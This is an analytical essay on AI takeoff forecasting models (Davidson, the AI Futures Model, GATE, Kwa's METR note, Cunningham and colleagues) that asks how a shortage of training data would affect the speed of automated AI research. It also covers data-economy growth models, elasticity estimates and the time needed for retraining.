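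The second row uses Davidson's figure of 31% a year for software growth after investors wake up to AI's economic potential, compounded continuously for eight years. Automation would shift the balance, in a direction that depends on whether it speeds up software more than it speeds up chips and spending.

These ratios compare the end of takeoff with its start, and the starting point is already high. Suppose software becomes a thousand times as efficient as in 2020 by the time AI can do everything. A run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP then takes 10³³ physical FLOP and, under the rule, needs about 58,000 trillion tokens. That is nearly 200 times the stock of public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate. The absolute figure is less reliable than the ratios, because Davidson took his training requirement from Cotra, and much of her range assumes data points far longer than a token. If the last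 tasks are hard because they need longer data points, the ratios in the table are too low. The model could then stay the same size while each data point grew, and the entire 10,000-fold increase in compute would go into processing more experience.

If a developer starts from a run with the best balance of parameters and tokens, and uses 10,000 times as much compute to train a larger model on the same amount of text, the loss falls only as far as it would in a balanced run with about 45 times the compute, according to the values that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla formula. The four orders of magnitude of added compute are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 in balanced runs. Davidson's code places 50% automation about 1.7 orders of magnitude above 20%, so AI progress would stall with roughly half of all tasks automated unless software made up the difference. This calculation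 is rough because it extends the formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to and assumes that the share of tasks AI can do follows the loss.

### Three later models

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model takes two input series, one for a leading laboratory's compute and one for its human workforce. Human and automated programmers write the code for experiments, which run on the laboratory's compute. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much each experiment is worth. The resulting research effort improves software efficiency. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, and more effective compute improves both the automated programmers and their taste. To estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding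 requires, the team extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete.

The model has no data input, but Eli Lifland, one of its developers, has said it assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. He added that data could be more or less of a bottleneck in practice. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Possible data bottlenecks were one of the two main reasons he gave for moving his own median from late 2030, the model's output, to mid-2032. The team's corrections in January 2026 slowed the modelled takeoff slightly but didn't change how the model treats data.

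The proportionality assumption matters most once AI does the research. If automation makes algorithms improve ten times as fast, the assumption implies that data improves ten times as fast too. That might be right for data that AI systems can write and check on a computer. It is much less plausible for data from customers, laboratories or factories, which doesn't arrive faster just because a company's programmers work faster.

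*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), written at Epoch AI, puts the feedback loop inside a model of the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's income among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software to maximize the value of consumption over time. Investment produces effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises the income available for the next round of investment. The D in one of its equations stands for the compute devoted to training, not for data. A system can also make up for limited training with more computation at the time of use. In one worked example, 100 times as much computation at the time of use substitutes for ten times as much in training. Under the rule of 20, this would reduce the training tokens needed by a factor of about three, but such substitution rarely spans more than a few orders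 of magnitude.

*GATE* includes limits on chip and software efficiency, rising costs for building chip factories quickly, and a cap on the heat that all the world's computers can give off, but no limit on data. It explicitly "abstracts away" from the availability and quality of data. It lists explicit data requirements as future work, to test whether a shortage would noticeably slow automation before AI reaches human level. It mentions synthetic data only in a footnote, as one of the stages of modern training that make it reasonable to treat training as a continuous process.

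The smallest of the three is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa published in February 2026. He reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. With S for software efficiency, L for human labour, C for compute and f for the share of AI research that AI can do,

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

As f rises, people can concentrate on the work that is left, so the effective amount of labour is L/(1−f). The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. A second equation makes f an S-shaped function of the logarithm of C × S, so AI approaches full automation without reaching it. In the median run, f passes 99% in 2032.

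Kwa's note never mentions training data, either as a parameter or as a limitation. A token requirement can still be derived from his compute series, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then roughly doubles each year for a while. Compute in 2032 is about 140 times its 2026 level, which under the rule of 20 requires about 12 times as many tokens. Software efficiency (S) contributes more to the forecast than compute does. It starts out growing fivefold a year, and in most of his simulations it rises by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 million by 2035. The note does not address whether those gains depend on new data.

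### How a software multiplier can hide a data assumption

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts both training data filtering and rotary embeddings, which represent word order inside a network, as software progress. Nobody can tell from the total efficiency gain how much each contributed.

This matters when a forecaster extends the trend. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency has tripled every year, with a factor of 2 from algorithms and a factor of 1.5 from better data. Extending the trend five more years gives a 243-fold gain. If algorithms keep improving but data does not, the gain is only 32-fold. The forecast is too high by a factor of 7.6, which is nearly a quarter of Davidson's gap when both are measured in orders of magnitude, even though it fit the past perfectly and contained no explicit claim about data.

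Filtering also uses up text. A developer who keeps the best tenth of a collection needs ten times as much raw text to fill the same training run. In the table above, a gain from software needs no extra tokens, but if that gain came from stricter filtering, the developer would need a larger pool of raw text. Conversely, a new algorithm that learns more from each token reduces the need for text, and the rule of 20 would then overstate the requirement.

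Filtering also improves the quality of data but not its coverage. But in a simulation with a single multiplier, any doubling of software efficiency brings AI equally close to automating every remaining task. *GATE* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that its framework reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension.

### Data as one of four ceilings

Epoch AI had treated data differently in August 2024, seven months before *GATE*, in a study of whether scaling could continue through 2030. The study estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by then.

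| Constraint | What the study expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 to 45 gigawatts for a network of US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, including images, video and audio | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | a minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

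Latency limits training because a network's layers must run one after another. Each step takes longer for a larger model, however many chips the developer owns, and processing more text per step stops helping beyond a certain point.

The study assumed that the lowest ceiling sets the limit, which economists call the case of fixed proportions. The researchers concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. Such a run has about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, so it would cover Davidson's central gap with physical compute alone. The rule of 20 gives about 8 trillion tokens for a run of GPT-4's size and about 820 trillion for the larger one. The larger figure is well above the central estimate for public text, but near the bottom of the study's range for all kinds of data.

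The data ceiling is also the least certain. Its upper end is over 3,000 times its lower end, while the other ranges in the table span factors of 30 to 100. Most of this uncertainty is about how much a model can learn per token from video and other media, which nobody had measured at the relevant scale. The range is too wide to predict whether data will run short, so the question was still open when later forecasting models left data out.

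The basis for this comparison has since changed. The 2024 study assumed that training compute would keep growing about fourfold a year, which doubles the demand for tokens each year under the rule of 20. With METR's 2.6-fold growth, demand would rise 1.6-fold a year. Developers have also moved more of their compute into reinforcement learning, where a model practises on tasks and a program or a judge scores the attempts. The stock of web text is little help in estimating how long that can continue.

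METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete rose faster after 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the AI Futures Model, considered the growth of reinforcement learning a very plausible explanation. In December 2025 he expected the pace to fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of the compute, because the compute spent on it could then grow no faster than the total. If he is right, the recent acceleration came partly from a new source of training experience, and anyone extrapolating from effective compute alone would count that part as software progress.

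### Why the modellers left data out, and the objections

*GATE* gives the most explicit justification for omitting a separate data input. It argues that few factors rival compute, adjusted for software, in predicting AI progress at scale, and cites scaling laws and the long record of general methods that succeeded by using more computation. But this evidence comes from years in which data kept up with compute. If developers always choose tokens in proportion to the square root of compute, compute alone predicts performance as well as compute and data combined, so the good fit can't show what happens once data falls behind.

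Another reason to leave data out is simplicity. Kwa wrote his note partly because he found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and very sensitive to one uncertain parameter. A data input would add several more parameters, and the modellers had no good measurements for any of them. Simplicity is a fair reason to keep data out of a model meant to be small, but it is a weaker defence of the dates, because leaving data out gives the same results as assuming that the supply of data always meets demand. That assumption is as specific as any value of σ, and arguably less cautious than the "deliberately conservative" choices Kwa made elsewhere, such as ruling out full automation.

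Some of the modellers also doubt that a shortage would last. Kwa thinks progress could stall if, among other things, laboratories found nothing new to spend their resources on. But he points out that they have already scaled up several kinds of training in turn, and that one or two more could keep progress going. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by claims that AI has reached a fundamental limit, because so many of them proved wrong over the last decade. The two limits he finds most plausible are poor data efficiency and the inability to keep learning on the job. But he suspects that AI could automate most AI research without overcoming either, because a developer could train on far more varied tasks and pool what thousands of deployed copies learn.

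Pooling experience in this way might well work over several years. It has less time to help in a takeoff that lasts months, because a deployed system learns how a project turned out only when the project ends. None of the models includes this delay.

A data shortage may also affect some tasks and spare others. Programming exercises are plentiful and a computer can check them, while records of how people run a factory or a long research project are scarce. Davidson's curve can't represent this difference, since one number determines its whole shape. If a user tries to do so by making the last tasks harder, while holding the requirement for 20% automation at 10³² FLOP, the first tasks become easier. Widening the gap from four to seven orders of magnitude lowers the requirement for the first 1% of tasks from 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Investors in the simulation then recognize AI's potential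 sooner and put money into it earlier, which a shortage of data for difficult work wouldn't be expected to cause.

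## Growth models in which data is an input of its own

The takeoff simulations of Davidson, the AI Futures Project and Kwa have no input for a data shortage. Cunningham and colleagues use a framework that can represent one. It is a network in which each node is a quantity, such as software efficiency (which they call algorithmic efficiency), AI capabilities, training compute or data, and each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce.

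### The strength of a feedback loop

The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The strength of a longer path is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1% more software efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.8%, then the path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

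The basic version of the model has two loops, and three elasticities describe them:

- a is the response of the yearly improvement in software to the level software has already reached.
- b is the response of that improvement to AI capabilities.
- c is the response of AI capabilities to software efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues speak of self-sustaining acceleration when the growth rate of software efficiency keeps rising although nobody adds researchers or chips. For that, a 1% rise in software efficiency has to increase the next improvement by more than 1%:

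a + b × c > 1

If the two terms sum to exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if they sum to less than 1, it slows down. In most industries a is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find, so the second term has to make up the difference. The elasticities can change after they are measured, so the condition can be true one year and false the next.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches nearly the same threshold using the mathematics of delayed feedback. He divides the research productivity gained from a small increase in capability by the productivity lost because further progress has become harder. If this ratio is above 1, gains amplify from one generation of models to the next. In his model, more money, staff or chips speed up progress without changing the ratio. By the same logic, a laboratory that buys a large dataset once gets better models sooner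 but does not start an acceleration.

### Holding data fixed

The fuller version of the network adds an arrow from data to capabilities, alongside the arrows from software efficiency and training compute. This does not change the condition for acceleration, because data is not part of either loop. A data shortage acts by weakening one of the arrows in the loops. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the reasons why b might fall. In their diagram, however, data and software both feed into capabilities, so a shortage should mainly reduce c.

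How far c falls depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that capability combines effective compute (X) and data (D) in the equal-weight formula given earlier for compute and data. Then

c = X^ρ / (X^ρ + D^ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

A 1% gain in training compute or in software efficiency raises X by 1%, so c measures the response to both. X and D both start at 1, so c starts at 0.5 for any value of σ, and after that only X rises.

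| σ | Capability after a tenfold rise in X | c at the start | c after a tenfold rise | c after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as high | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3.2 times as high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 times as high | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Measuring c at the start would not distinguish the three rows. If a is 0.6 and b is 1, values chosen only for illustration, the sum a + b × c starts at 1.1, just enough for acceleration. After the tenfold rise, it is 1.36 if σ is 2, still 1.1 if σ is 1, and 0.69 if σ is 0.5. In the last case, acceleration ends when c falls to 0.4, which happens once effective compute has grown by only 50%.

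Capability growth holds up even less well than software growth in that case. Cunningham and colleagues show that the condition for capabilities to accelerate adds another term to the sum, the percentage change in c for each 1% gain in software efficiency. With σ at 0.5, this term starts at −0.5, lowering the sum to 0.6. Software efficiency would then accelerate at the start, while the growth of capabilities would already be slowing.

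They think the term is close to zero in reality, because capabilities have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But datasets grew along with compute in those years, so this trend is compatible with any of the three rows.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

So far capability has been a single number, but Cunningham and colleagues also divide it into narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so software progress can accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

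They give a shortage of data as one way this could happen. Ordinary scaling might make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, a well-defined task that computers already do well, but leave it worse than people at other practical work for which good data is lacking. Their equations do not include this shortage, but we can add it using the example above. If narrow capabilities need no scarce data, and broad ones combine effective compute and a fixed stock of data with σ at 0.5, a millionfold improvement in software would not quite double broad capabilities. With σ at 1, it would multiply them by a thousand.

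The authors call the clean division a strong simplification. They expect narrow gains wherever a computer can easily check the result, which includes much of programming and mathematics. They also say that a system good only at optimising benchmarks might discover a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples, and that broad capabilities would then catch up quickly. A forecaster who uses the condition a + b × c > 1 to date a takeoff is therefore predicting when a change will happen inside AI laboratories. Predicting when that change will reach law firms and factories is a separate forecast, which depends more on data.

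### Paying for data out of growth

A fixed stock of data is a harsh assumption, because a richer company or country can collect more. The largest version of the network therefore includes a loop in which better AI raises output and output pays for new data. Output can mean the whole economy's production or a single AI company's revenue. Investment in chips follows the same route, and the combined strength of the two loops is

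(response of output to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to training compute + response of capabilities to data)

Cunningham and colleagues add this channel to two others: the research loop described above and a loop in which output pays for the chips used in research. Acceleration follows if the three sum to more than 1.

In the example with equal weights, the responses to compute and data inside the second bracket always add up to 1. If data becomes scarce relative to compute and σ is below 1, the response to compute falls and the response to data rises by the same amount. So σ has no effect on this channel as long as growth pays for more of both. It still affects the outcome through the research loop, and wherever data cannot be bought as fast as chips.

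The first factor, how strongly output responds to capabilities, is harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If output responds weakly, all the economic loops will be weak, however useful the data is. An AI company's budget responds much faster, but investors provide most of it, so it depends more on their expectations than on revenue.

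The method for adding up loops comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, produces growth without limit within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as task automation advances fast enough.

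For data, the result of such a calculation depends on an assumption that Cunningham and colleagues borrow from the theory of capital: 1% more output brings 1% more new data each year. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for machines, which people buy, but much data is created as a record of work that people do.

### Data as a by-product of activity

Economists began to model data as an input of its own before language models became a large business. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's 2020 model, data raises productivity directly, and many firms can use the same data at once. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, object that such a model misses the main tension, which is between increasing and diminishing returns. Large firms gain more from data and produce more of it, which suggests increasing returns, but each additional observation improves a given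 prediction by less.

In one such model, a firm looks for the best way to make its product, and the best way keeps shifting. Each sale gives the firm one noisy clue about it. The firm's stock of knowledge is the precision of its forecast, which is 1 divided by the expected squared error, and each clue adds the same amount of precision. If one clue leaves an expected squared error of 1, ten leave 0.1 and a hundred leave 0.01, so the first nine additional clues reduce the error by 0.9 and the next ninety reduce it by only 0.09.

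Knowledge also becomes outdated as the target moves, and a firm that knows more loses a larger share of its knowledge. If the target drifts with a variance of 0.1 per period, a firm with a precision of 1 keeps 91% of its knowledge into the next period, while a firm with a precision of 10 keeps half.

These two forces make a young firm's growth S-shaped. At first it has little data, so its product is poor, it sells little and it learns slowly. It may sell at a loss just to collect data, and Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days. As the firm gathers more data, its product improves, it sells more and its growth speeds up. Growth eventually levels off when new data only replaces what has gone out of date.

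An economy that uses data only in this way stops growing too. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that data could sustain growth only if perfect foresight made output infinite and nothing relevant to production were truly random. They consider both conditions unlikely. *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (2021) also finds a limit on what data can contribute to growth, but traces it to people's reluctance to give up their privacy. In a companion model, *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021), past use of data makes further data less valuable, and the amount each person provides may eventually decline.

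Farboodi and Veldkamp allow one exception, in which firms use data for research and each improvement is permanent. A steady flow of data can then sustain growth. The exception applies to AI laboratories because they use data this way, but it only allows growth to continue, and a takeoff requires more than that.

### By-product data for training AI

The model closest to AI training, in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), reaches a much more dramatic result. It divides the economy into tasks, each with its own data. Doing a task adds to its data, whether a person or a machine does it, so workers gradually train the machines that replace them. Machines' productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data for that task and η, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the returns to data diminish. Unlike a firm's knowledge of its customers,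 this data does not become outdated. For example, a recording of a surgical procedure is just as useful for learning the procedure ten years later.

More data raises output with an elasticity of η, and more output brings new data one for one. The strength of this feedback loop is therefore η, which is less than 1, so data alone cannot sustain an acceleration. Farboodi and colleagues find that with a fixed amount of capital, automation may be fast at first but always becomes slow. The share of tasks that people still do declines as a power of time, so the last tasks take a long time to automate.

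Once machines do almost every task, reinvesting output in more machines makes growth explode in finite time, even with steeply diminishing returns to data. At that point, 1% more capital yields about 1% more output, so the capital loop alone has a strength of 1, exactly enough for steady exponential growth. Data adds η, and any positive η takes the total above that threshold, although capital contributes most of the total.

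The other requirement is that data never stops being useful, and this is where the two models differ most. Farboodi and colleagues derive D^η from the Chinchilla formula. They assume a network so large that only the data penalty, B/D^β, is left. They also assume that productivity is the reciprocal of the loss, perhaps raised to some power, which they call a "substantial" assumption. And they drop E, the error that even a perfect predictor would make. With E restored, the reciprocal of the loss has a ceiling. Using the values Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.98 and E is 1.82, so unlimited data and parameters would raise the reciprocal by only 9%. The economy would then level off, as it does in the model of Farboodi and Veldkamp. Which version is right depends on whether the economic value of an AI model follows its total error or only the part that training can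 remove, and neither growth model comes with evidence on that.

The pattern of automation depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at most 1/η, machines eventually do every task. If η equals 0.37, Besiroglu and colleagues' value for β, this cut-off is 2.7, far above the elasticity of 0.67 in Davidson's takeoff model. If the elasticity is above the cut-off, capital can concentrate in the tasks that already have the most data, while people keep doing the others.

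Data from one task may also help with another. Farboodi and colleagues show that if a chain of such spillovers links every task to every other, full automation follows in the long run, whatever the elasticities. But it can take a long time when the links are strong among a few data-rich sectors and weak elsewhere. Those sectors automate quickly and mostly generate data for themselves, while people still do most of the work in the wider economy. This is the same split as between narrow and broad capabilities, with data as the explicit cause.

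The model describes tasks that leave usable records, as driving does for companies that build self-driving cars. For many other tasks, AI developers pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples. Farboodi and colleagues regard this as a "cold start" problem that will pass once machines can do the task at all, or once recording people at work becomes easier. They may be right, but the cold start falls in the years that most timeline forecasts cover.

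By-product data also accumulates slowly. At constant output, a stock of records that took ten years to build takes another ten to double. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect the wider economic loops to run slower than the research loop, and leave those wider loops out of their calibration. In a takeoff that lasts months on a fixed stock of chips, most of the new data would have to come from a faster source.

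### Letting compute produce the data

Suppose a laboratory reserves a constant share of its chips for running models that write and check training data, and makes a new dataset for each generation of models. Better software lets those chips produce more data. Let m be the percentage increase in useful data for each 1% gain in software efficiency. The network then has an additional path, in which software efficiency raises the supply of data, data raises capabilities, and capabilities raise software efficiency.

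Software now affects capabilities in two ways, and the full response is

c = s + (1 − s) × m

where s is the direct response through effective compute, the quantity in the table above. With σ at 0.5, the most pessimistic row of that table changes as follows when better software raises effective compute.

| m | c at the start | c after a tenfold rise in effective compute | c in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
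| 0 (data fixed) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 1 (data keeps pace) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If data and compute are poor substitutes, c ends up at m instead of zero. In the earlier illustration, with a at 0.6 and b at 1, acceleration needed a c above 0.4. Any m above 0.4 would therefore sustain acceleration, even at a value of σ that stopped it almost immediately when data was fixed. Reserving chips leaves the laboratory fewer to train on, but reserving a constant share does not change any of the elasticities. Software that lets a model learn more from each existing token also acts like a high m, so it matters whether past progress has been data-augmenting.

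A better model may also write better data with the same computation, which adds a shorter loop from capabilities to data and back. Let q be the percentage improvement in the data for each 1% gain in capability. The response becomes

c = (s + (1 − s) × m) / (1 − (1 − s) × q)

This raises c from 0.75 to 1 at the starting point, where m and q are both 0.5. The initial gain in capability produces better data, which adds a second gain a quarter as large, and each later gain is a quarter of the one before. If q were close to 1 and compute gave little direct help, each gain would be almost as large as the last, and a small initial improvement would add up to a very large one.

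The outcome now depends on m and q, and both can be low. A model that writes variations on what it already knows raises D if D counts tokens, but adds little useful data. Both m and q presumably vary by subject and are higher where a program can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, while laboratories may be able to more easily expand the data they use after initial training. They add that people are only beginning to learn how to build good practice tasks for AI, and that AI systems could help design them. This supports a positive m but doesn't establish its value.

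### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

The paper's calibration has no data term. It rearranges the condition for acceleration into a product of three factors that has to exceed 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to software efficiency

The first factor is r, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. For the third factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in training compute has come with a gain of about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. The second factor then has to be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus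 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They have almost no direct evidence on that factor, so they estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Studies had not shown any clear gain in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above that model, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. This calculation is inexact because the survey appeared with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and they note that people's labour is only one input to research, so total productivity rises by less. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, so the latest point may well have raised productivity more than the first.

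Data could move the threshold in either direction. The figure of 6.5 comes from models that differ in training data as well as compute. In the equal-weight example with σ at 1, if tokens grow as the square root of compute, data would account for a third of the measured gain. Without that third, the threshold would be 23%, far above the estimate of 9%.

A higher return to research would have the opposite effect, lowering the threshold for self-sustaining progress. The estimate that software efficiency triples each year was published in 2024 and covers the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list Epoch AI's newer estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process, which counts better data as software. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, reversing the paper's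 conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They add that the evidence for bottlenecks, including data, is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Two estimates of σ for research, and none for data

The best attempt to measure substitution inside AI laboratories concerns compute and labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked what happens once AI can fully replace human researchers but the number of chips stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and labour is above 1, the supply of automated researchers can drive an explosion, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, compute for experiments limits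 progress, and an explosion requires the response of software improvement to past improvement (*a*) to exceed 1 by itself. In that case, a constant team of human researchers would also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The same reasoning applies to data. If σ is below 1 and the stock of data is fixed, c shrinks towards zero and the condition a + b × c > 1 reduces to a > 1, at least as long as b does not grow to compensate.

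Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms respond by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and researchers are good substitutes. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.6% rise in research compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

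A second estimate changes one assumption. A laboratory may have to test ideas at nearly the size of its largest model, so the relevant input is the number of experiments of that size it can afford. Because the largest models grew so quickly, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this definition, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

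| | Research compute and labour | Near-frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| What it implies | explosion possible on fixed chips | explosion very unlikely on fixed chips |

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of experiments that research compute allows constant by construction, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. According to a later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the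 same for ten years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

No comparable estimate exists for compute and data at the level of a whole laboratory. Experiments on training runs measure only how far extra computation can replace fresh text. The closest work is in finance, where *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production* (Abis and Veldkamp, 2021) used hiring and wages at investment managers to infer how much data each firm held and how data and labour combine to produce knowledge. The results suggest that labour's share of income in such work may fall. However, the paper measures data against labour rather than compute, and in an industry that uses data to forecast prices. *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, a review by Veldkamp and Chung, describes the whole field as nascent and gives much of its space to open questions.

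The method of Whitfill and Wu would work for data if researchers had the prices and quantities. A firm that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to the elasticity of that input, so researchers could compare a laboratory's spending on data and compute to learn how strongly capabilities respond to each. They could then estimate σ from how spending on the two changed as chips became cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. They ask the companies to publish the figures and suggest that researchers could otherwise piece together partial ones from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

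## Models of retraining time in a software intelligence explosion

In the growth equations of Cunningham and colleagues, a gain in software efficiency raises AI capabilities at once, but in practice most gains have to wait for a training run. A better network design or dataset doesn't improve the model currently doing the research, only a successor trained with it. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months. If AI systems did all the research and improved the software every few weeks, these runs could become the slowest part of the process. Tom Davidson examined this problem in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

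Some improvements work on an existing model. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps, and quantization, which stores parameters less precisely so the model costs less to run. He adds fine-tuning with a "perhaps", because it is a form of training, though usually much shorter than the main run.

These gains can be large. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, cites an analysis in which a single technique of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain as much as multiplying training compute by more than five, and occasionally by about a hundred. But the gains may run out quickly if the underlying model never changes.

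Developers usually have to wait for a training run before a model can benefit from new data. A model can read a manual in its prompt, and fine-tuning can teach it from a modest set of examples, but training on many trillions of new tokens takes a long time.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate of r

How much retraining time matters depends on how fast progress would accelerate without it, which depends on r, the returns to software research. Eth and Davidson explain r with an imaginary laboratory where one automated researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months, so progress is slowing and r is about 0.6. If it takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, so progress is accelerating and r is about 1.7. If this second pattern continues,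 each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the first eight months.

The empirical values of r come mainly from an Epoch AI study of image recognition, which measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other areas range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

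Eth and Davidson then adjust r in three ways. Gains from prompting, fine-tuning and similar techniques multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Software also gives AI new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which might double r again, to a range of about 1 to 4. The third adjustment lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more chips for their experiments, while in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed. They put the chance of such an explosion at 30% to 60%, provided that hardware stays constant and people do not intervene.

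The range includes values above and below the threshold of 1, and the adjustments that produce it are based mostly on judgement. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the continuing disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, saying that empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts from the same image-recognition estimate and gives a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

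### How many doublings it takes to double the pace

A forecaster also needs to know how sharply progress accelerates when r is above 1. One measure is the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. It follows from the growth law for research. Suppose that twice as many researchers work exactly twice as fast (λ = 1). Then θ equals 1/r, and once AI does all the research, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to

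S^(1 − 1/r)

After n doublings of software, the growth rate has risen by a factor of 2^(n(1 − 1/r)). It has doubled when n(1 − 1/r) = 1, which gives

n = r/(r − 1)

An r of 2 gives two doublings, 1.25 gives five and 1.1 gives eleven. As r falls towards 1, n rises without limit, so a small error in r changes n a great deal when r is close to 1. n falls to 1 only if ideas do not get harder to find at all.

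The formula is the fastest case, because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way and also compete for experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* combines both effects in a parameter p, the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers suddenly doubles. The formula then becomes

n = r/(p(r − 1))

With the paper's median values, an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, software must double 20 times before the pace of progress doubles. In the part of the paper's range for r where progress accelerates, the middle value is about 1.9, which lowers the number of doublings to about seven. Davidson used five in his retraining note, and thought the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

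### One extra doubling for retraining

Davidson divides AI progress into two steps, improving the software and retraining the model, and assumes that they happen one after the other. To double the overall pace, a laboratory has to halve the time both steps take. Under his central estimate, five doublings of software make the AI researchers productive enough to halve the time spent improving the software.

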